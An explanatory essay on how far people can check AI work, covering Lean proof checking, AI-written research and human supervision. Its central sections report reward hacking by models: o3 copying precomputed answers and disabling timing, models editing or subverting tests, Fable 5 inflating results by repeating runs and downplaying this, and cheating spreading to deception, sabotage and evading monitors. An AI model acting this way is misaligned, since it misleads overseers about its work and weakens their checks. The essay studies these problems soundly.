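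Proof checkers are programs too, and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel wrongly accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker because of an unrelated bug in that checker. He and colleagues submitted a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example of the kernel bug.

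AI models have become very good at finding such bugs and have also helped to remove them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. The checking of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not depend only on Claude's own checker. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and checkers that Claude did not write also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

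### What people still have to read

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

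People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem may apply only to numbers that meet some condition, but an error in the definitions means that no number meets it. The theorem is then true but worthless, and every checker will accept its proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had very little to read. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted before the proof existed. It says that for every complex number $s$,

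$$\zeta(s) = 0,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\; s \neq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\mathrm{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person has to read, including four related theorems in the release. A shorter version of the proof, at 76,000 lines, needs the same reading.

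Experts had to take some care with even this one line. The zeta function has no value at $s = 1$, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that the first version of the statement left out the condition $s \neq 1$, and that two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The omission did no harm because the arbitrary value is about −0.977, but a value of 0 would have made the statement trivially false.

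Other statements need far more reading. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to a Xena post, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check might assume so.

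A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it can change the meaning until the proof passes Lean's check. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the company's written proof. The mismatch doesn't make the formal theorem any less true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it.

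The same division of labour applies to software. An engineer could ask an agent to prove that a shop's refund code never pays a customer more than they spent. A proof-checking program could confirm the proof without anybody reading the code, but the code might still send £10 to a customer who is owed £30. To rule that out, the engineer has to write down exactly how much a customer is owed in each case, including for damaged goods and late deliveries. No program can check whether those rules are the ones the shop wants.

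### Research without a complete check

For most skilled work, nobody can write down in advance what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work using what they call "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage for each question. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results.

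The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote two complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to score well without doing the intended task. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them, and supplied a script that reproduced every result. A reviewer who reran the script would not have found the faults, which were in the agents' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew from them.

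Experts took days to find these faults, even though they had spent months on the same questions. The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models may do better.

Ordinary peer review is faster but much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, as Leike and Christiano's argument requires, but these results suggest that people often review papers poorly.

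Reviewers who see only a finished paper may also miss how the author reached the results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers (84%). Their findings highlighted the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

A numerical target makes research easier to check, but it doesn't make it completely checkable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the models' methods with a recent human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, but the model apparently got there by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

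The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a higher score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores are normally distributed around the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it. A reader who sees only that score can't tell it from a real gain. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

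Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of a model's research carefully, which reduces the benefit of using it. Epoch could discover the problem by reading the models' records and discounting the repeated runs, but judging originality also required people who knew the earlier work.

### Mistakes that look right

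Whether better models need less checking depends partly on whether their remaining mistakes are as easy to spot. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues examined several families of language models, up to GPT-4. The early models often avoided difficult questions. Larger models with more training in following instructions answered more questions correctly, but they also more often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided. People who checked the answers often missed these errors.

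Those models are now obsolete, and current ones would probably get most of the same questions right. A later study suggests the pattern continued, although it tested AI checkers instead of people. According to a summary that OKX reposted, Yefan Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that weak models made obvious errors while strong ones produced elegant but wrong solutions. Using a more powerful checker sometimes helped only slightly.

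Neither study shows that people are worse off with a better model. Whether they are depends on how fast the error rate falls compared with how fast the errors become harder to spot. Researchers can measure both on questions with known answers, but they often can't in open-ended work, because the errors that reviewers miss aren't counted.

### What greater capability does to each kind of work

The table sorts some kinds of work by how quickly, cheaply and completely people can check them. The entries are rough, and a single project usually contains several kinds.

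| Work | Time and cost of a check | How complete it is | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of an agreed statement | Minutes to hours of computer time | Complete, if the statement is right | People can stop reading proofs, and more work becomes provable |
| Code with automated tests | Usually minutes | Covers only the cases tested | Fewer failures in tests, so more of the remaining ones lie outside them |
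| Research with a numerical target | Hours or days to repeat the runs | Confirms the score, but not its originality or value | Larger real gains, but also more skilful ways to inflate a score |
| Factual writing | Often longer than writing it | Nearly complete, if someone checks every claim | Fewer errors, but more plausible ones |
| Open-ended research | Days of scarce experts' time | Partial, and experts disagree | Sound engineering can hide weak judgment |
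| Long-term plans and forecasts | Years | Partial, since luck affects the outcome | Plans become more persuasive long before anyone knows whether they work |

If Wei's law is right, models will improve fastest at the work near the top of the table, where developers can easily check answers during training. People could then reduce supervision soonest where progress is fastest. But success at that work is weak evidence about how well models do the work lower in the table. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most impressive things an AI has done, gives a company almost no reason to skip reviewing a five-year plan.

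People can also make work easier to check. A teacher who prepares an answer key turns a hard marking job into a quick comparison, and tests do something similar for code. Before the online shop's agent moves a database, the engineer could require it to work on a copy. An independent program could then compare every old record with its new version in minutes and catch any that were missing or altered. The engineer would still have to work out which records the agent was supposed to change.

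## Reward hacking and how it changes with capability

Comparing old records with new ones is a good check on a database move only if the agent has to move the records correctly to pass it. Agents sometimes find other ways to pass a check. Suppose the engineer asks an agent to fix a refund bug and tells it to keep going until all the tests pass. The agent could get them to pass by repairing the code, but it could also do so by deleting the failing test, or by adding a line that returns the right refund for the one order in the test and leaves every other refund wrong.

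Deleting the test and writing code for a single order are both reward hacking, because they earn a passing score without fixing the bug. An engineer can run automated tests on everything a fast agent produces, but reward hacking makes those tests miss errors. Greater capability could make the problem better or worse, because a more capable agent has less need to cheat on work it can do properly but is also better at finding ways to cheat.

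### How training produces reward hacking

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and training reinforces whatever raises the score.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case from OpenAI. The company built a scoring model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention goblins. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train newer models, which also mentioned goblins excessively.

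How much a model learns to cheat depends on how often honest work succeeds. Suppose in 1,000 attempts at a task, a model solves it honestly 300 times and cheats its way past the tests 10 times. Cheating earns about 3% of the rewards, so training mostly strengthens honest work. On a harder task, the model might solve it honestly only 10 times and still cheat 10 times, so cheating earns half the rewards, and on a task the model can't do at all, every reward comes from cheating.

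A weaker model may never find the cheat in its 1,000 attempts, and training can't reinforce something the model never does. A stronger model tries more approaches and finds flaws the weaker one missed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one training setup with an exploitable checker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) ended up cheating 8% of the time. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had also learned to follow instructions cheated at least 48% of the time.

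### Early experiments on stronger optimisation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable systems exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They then trained systems of different sizes on each reward and compared the flawed score with the true one. In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the systems became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

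In one traffic task, the system controlled a car joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped it on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed because the other cars greatly outnumbered it. Someone who had watched only the smaller models would have had little warning that larger ones would do this.

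In other cases, greater capability did no harm. One video-game reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points under the game's normal scoring.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as a developer optimises a proxy harder. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller proxies on its choices.

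The simplest way to optimise a proxy is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one it scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For this method, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the curve looks like this:

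| $d$ | True score | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | █████████ |
| 2 | 1.6 | ████████████████ |
| 3 | 2.1 | █████████████████████ |
| 4 | 2.4 | ████████████████████████ |
| 5 | 2.5 | █████████████████████████ |
| 6 | 2.4 | ████████████████████████ |
| 7 | 2.1 | █████████████████████ |
| 8 | 1.6 | ████████████████ |
| 9 | 0.9 | █████████ |
| 10 | 0 | |

The score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5, and the whole gain is gone when $d$ is 10. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only for illustration. Reaching $d = 5$ this way would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers. A developer who watched only the proxy score could miss the decline, because the proxy score can keep rising after the true score starts to fall.

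Random error in the proxy explains why the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it eventually falls. If the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

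When quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, and a higher proxy score is still better than a lower one. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because hard optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps scoring them higher well past the point where length helps.

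They found that a larger proxy helped, because $\beta$ fell steadily as its size increased. They also optimised two models, one with five times as many parameters as the other, against the same proxies. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Its true score peaked at almost the same $d$, and the gap between its proxy score and true score was about the same. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, even found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

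In these experiments, the harm came from how hard developers optimized for the proxy measure, and a bigger model did not make it worse. But Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, and they warned that their formula might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which models have since done.

### Answers that convince people when they are wrong

People's judgments are also an imperfect measure, and models can learn to exploit them during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests available, because the people who would judge the programs mostly checked them with a few simple tests of their own.

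Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and they earned bonuses for correct judgments. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved more of the wrong answers afterward.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
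| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the checking rule, the error rate $p$ stayed about the same, but the detection rate $d$ fell, dropping from about 70% to 52% for programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but those programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. In its answers to the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

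Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the reward measure rather than from training itself. The models were very small by current standards, and a capable evaluator with more time would catch more errors. However, the experiment shows how a model can look better to its overseers without being better, which is when they are most likely to reduce their checks.

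### Cheating by recent models

By 2025, models were cheating in ways that clearly weren't misunderstandings. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also disabled the mechanism that timed it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

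o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks, but in about 30% on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that it cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the entire scoring program, though they were also harder. Adding "Please do not cheat" to one of them made no difference, and o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts either way. People attempting METR's tasks could also earn more money by scoring higher, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

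Cheating is often hard to tell from a clever solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by creating coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. They took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 2 when the test passes only if it returns 3. They told each model to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong.

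GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, passed 76% of the realistic software tasks in which the tests had one wrong expected value, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined "equals" in the program so that every comparison came out true, or counted how many times the test had called a function and changed the answer to match.

Small changes to the setup can greatly affect how often models cheat. On short puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but on realistic software tasks similar wording cut it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model give up and ask for a human lowered the 54% to 9%. This option worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1, so a remedy for one model may not work on another.

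The rates were still high in early 2026. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. In some apparently successful runs on very long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Rogero cites the risk report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one task set, which required agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

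Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its time-horizon tasks more often than any other public model, and did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. A company that reduces oversight because a model scored well may be relying on a score the model got partly by cheating.

Much of this evidence comes from tests, but models also cheat in ordinary work. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the processes meant to check them. In nearly 2% of the sessions, this behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to cheat on a test, so a flaw in a measure can harm people unconnected to it.

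### Why studies disagree about capability

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents one set of tests to work with and kept another set hidden. Nearly every model did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, but it did not disappear even for the strongest.

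*SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* measure different things. In *SpecBench*, a weak model may produce a gap without deliberately cheating, by writing clumsy code that happens to fit the visible tests. A stronger model can write a proper solution, so it has less need for a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* tasks have no proper solution, so extra skill can help a model pass only by helping it cheat.

Together they suggest that greater capability reduces cheating on tasks a model becomes able to do, and can increase it on tasks the model still can't do. If the online shop kept giving its agents the same refund bugs, each new agent would probably cheat less. But people give better agents harder work, which agents are less likely to complete honestly.

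A brief trial on that harder work could also miss the problem. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put deliberate loopholes into text-based games and had models play several in a row. Models often needed a few games to find a loophole, but once a model had used one, it almost always cheated again.

### Whether training has lowered the rate

Cheating fell sharply in some of the models released in September 2026. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) used AI judges to examine 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. The judges counted a run as cheating only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a flaw in a way relevant to its grade. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which a model cheated in at least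 one successful run.

| Developer | Older model | Mid-2026 model | September 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The most common cheat was to look up the official solution in the project's version history, a record of every change to the code. A drop in this cheat accounts for most of the overall decline. Across the five benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that cases fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

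Luo and colleagues do not credit better training with the fall in cheating. The models did not all run under the same conditions, and some may have had less access to the version history or the internet. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, which could hide some cheating, but this explains little of the fall. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. On another benchmark, Fable 5.1 cheated slightly more often than Fable 5 (3.0% against 1.5%), but there were too few cases for the difference to mean much.

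Other results make it more plausible that training helps. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never cheated, and they succeeded more often than GPT-4o, which cheated in 0.9% of cases. A model can therefore be both capable and honest on a given set of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate of cheating, at 13.9%.

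However, a low cheating rate on one set of tasks can be a poor predictor of the rate on another. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts to recreate programs, although its predecessor never cheated on Thaman's benchmark. Fable 5.1 had a cheating rate of 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, but it cheated in more than half of the runs in peralice's small experiment, which offered a tempting shortcut.

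Developers can also lower the measured rate of cheating without making a model more honest. The obvious remedy is to penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to catch, and cites experiments in which models under strong pressure learned to evade monitoring. In 2025 METR found it reassuring that most cheating was obvious, because models described what they were doing and the resulting programs usually failed visibly. If that kind of cheating disappeared, METR wrote, people would need to check more carefully that the problem was really solved.

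METR prefers to fix the flaw that the model exploited, but fixing one flaw can leave others open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route through the version history and confirmed that the old cheat no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They found this second route only by letting agents try again, so each repair needs another round of testing. That testing is likely to matter more with more capable agents, which are better at finding whatever the repair missed.

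### How cheating spreads to other misconduct

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that cheating can do much more harm than distorting test scores. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real training tasks where those tricks worked. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased how often the model deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research.

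Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback, a standard remedy. This removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Someone who judged the model by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved, and might have given it more freedom on the complex tasks where it still misbehaved.

A different remedy, "inoculation prompting", worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer goes against its instructions, so it may be less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. Nobody understands well why this works, and later research found gaps in the method. It also limits only the spread from cheating to other rule-breaking, so developers still have to deal with the cheating itself.

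Denison and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a weaker version of the same effect. They trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and a few models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the finding striking but notes that the training was artificial, and rates the overall evidence on reward hacking as weak but positive.

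Anthropic's experiment was partly artificial too, since most developers don't give their models a guide to cheating. But a capable enough model can discover the tricks on its own. Cheating on a trivial test may therefore be a sign of more serious misconduct elsewhere, so overseers have reason to investigate it even when it did no damage.

### Which effect has been stronger so far

Until the middle of 2026, models' ability to find flaws grew faster than developers' success in training them not to use those flaws, at least on difficult software tasks. Luo and colleagues compared tasks that both an older and a newer model had passed. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had not, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 where GPT-5.1 had not. In each comparison, the older model cheated on only one task where the newer model had not. The flaws that the newer models used were also present when the older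 models did the tasks.

The September models may mark a turning point, and the falls from 73% to 11% and from 68% to zero should be taken seriously. Training probably explains part of them. But the evidence is only a few months old, and it mostly concerns one well-known trick that developers could easily have trained against or blocked. It is much weaker evidence about tricks that nobody has noticed yet, which a more capable model is more likely to find.

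An engineer can't tell from a model's version number whether it will cheat more or less than an older model on a particular job, but can make cheating harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, though it also made models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. A shop that uses an agent to fix its refund code could let the agent see most of the tests and keep a few on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. If a fix passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the engineer knows to review it.

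## How well people supervise systems that rarely fail

Hidden tests can show an engineer which fixes to review, but the engineer still has to find what is wrong with them. The checking rule treats the chance of finding the fault, called the detection rate, as fixed, but in practice it depends partly on how often the agent fails. A reviewer who finds a fault in one change in 20 has a reason to read closely and gets plenty of practice. If only one change in 1,000 is faulty, the same reviewer could read carefully for months and find nothing.

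### Watching a machine that works

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants where automatic controls had taken over most of the operators' work. The operators still had to watch for faults and take control or call somebody more experienced when they found one.

People are bad at both monitoring a system and taking over from it when they rarely have to act. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, applies this to self-driving cars that rely on a person to take over in an emergency.

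Taking control is also hard for someone out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a novice keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who spends years only watching may start to overshoot too.

Anyone who takes over also needs to know what the system has been doing, which researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the idea, has described an "automation conundrum" in which, as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots with faulty automated help had error rates of around 55%, even when they could have caught the problem by checking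 information they already had.

Unlike someone watching a dial, an engineer reviewing an agent's code can take a break between changes, so the half-hour limit applies mainly to watching an agent live. But the engineer still has to keep looking for problems that rarely occur, and users of coding agents often end up approving requests without reading them.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

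Careful checking takes effort, and companies may have to pay for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that this becomes harder as AI improves. Suppose inspecting an item costs a reviewer $1 of effort, and anyone who inspects a faulty item finds the fault. If the AI's error rate is $p$ and only caught errors earn a bonus $b$, an inspection earns $pb$ on average. The reviewer will therefore inspect only if

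$$b \geq \frac{1}{p}$$

The company might instead pay for every item that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who doesn't inspect still gets paid whenever the AI was right, so inspecting raises the chance of payment by only $p$. The payment must again be at least $1/p$, but now the company pays it on every item.

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus for a caught error | Average cost per item | Smallest payment for a correct item | Average cost per item |
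|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $1 | $20 | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Paying reviewers only for the errors they catch looks much cheaper, because the company rarely pays the bonus. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who inspects 1,000 items has a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing. A $1,000 bonus also gives reviewers a strong reason to report errors that aren't real, so someone has to check their reports.

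Bastani and Cachon call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a Wharton summary, a rational company might respond by delaying better AI, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. But if a single error could bankrupt the company, it may most need a human reviewer when motivating one is most expensive.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the error rate. They prove a weaker limit for any other rule that depends only on accuracy, such as a large prize for a perfect record. For a reviewer who values every dollar equally, average pay must then grow at least in proportion to $\ln(1/p)$. As the error rate falls from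 5% to 0.1%, $1/p$ rises 50-fold but $\ln(1/p)$ rises only 2.3-fold. A different pay rule might therefore reduce the problem considerably, but no rule based only on accuracy removes it.

Their solution is for the company to plant errors in the AI's output on a share $\rho$ of items and pay a bonus $b$ for correcting them. In the $1 example, the reviewer then inspects whenever $\rho b$ is at least $1. If the company plants errors in 5% of items, a $20 bonus is enough however reliable the AI becomes. The average cost is about $1 per item, and the company already knows which reports of planted errors are right.

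Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest slightly altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people corrected. Their proof also assumes that reviewers are rational and know how often the company plants errors, so it doesn't show that a tired person would stay alert.

### When workers choose whether to check

Most employees have no bonus for finding errors, and decide for themselves how closely to check an AI's work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. An employee who finds an error redoes the task. Once the employee has delegated a task, checking is worthwhile only if

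$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi'(0) > C_v'(0)$$

Here $p_a$ is the chance that the AI gets the task right, $p_w$ is the chance that the employee does, $b$ is what the employee gains from success, $\ell$ is what they lose from failure, and $C_w$ is the cost of redoing the task. The term $\phi'(0)$ is the rate at which the employee finds errors with the first bit of checking effort, which measures checking skill, and $C_v'(0)$ is the cost of that effort.

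The left side shrinks as the AI's error rate, $1-p_a$, falls. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 95%, the error rate falls from 35% to 5%, and an employee needs seven times as much checking skill before any checking is worthwhile. Employees with less skill than that will stop checking altogether. This is the right decision if they bear the whole loss from a failure, but a company often loses more from a mistake than the employee who let it through does.

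Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in behaviour. In the model, workers do best by delegating either everything or nothing. Of two fast workers with almost the same checking skill, one may do every task by hand while the other delegates every task and checks the results. Slower workers gain more from delegating, and slower workers who are poor at checking delegate everything and check nothing. Better AI can therefore improve the work of good checkers while making the work of some others worse, even though everyone acts rationally and judges the AI correctly.

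People often misjudge how good an AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases what the two achieve together. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little effort on each project, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI makes their joint results worse. Underrating the AI slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it.

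### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether better AI makes people less careful. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skill, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised on the first 12 applications, and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

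| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% |
| 75% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 84.8% |

The study is best known for finding that recruiters with the 85% AI made worse decisions than those with the 75% AI. The gap in plain accuracy was only one percentage point, which chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was clearer on a score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence (p ≈ 0.05). The effect on effort was much stronger. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent no longer than those without any.

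The results don't show that recruiters did worse with good AI than with no AI, although some accounts make this stronger claim. The recruiters with perfect AI did best of all.

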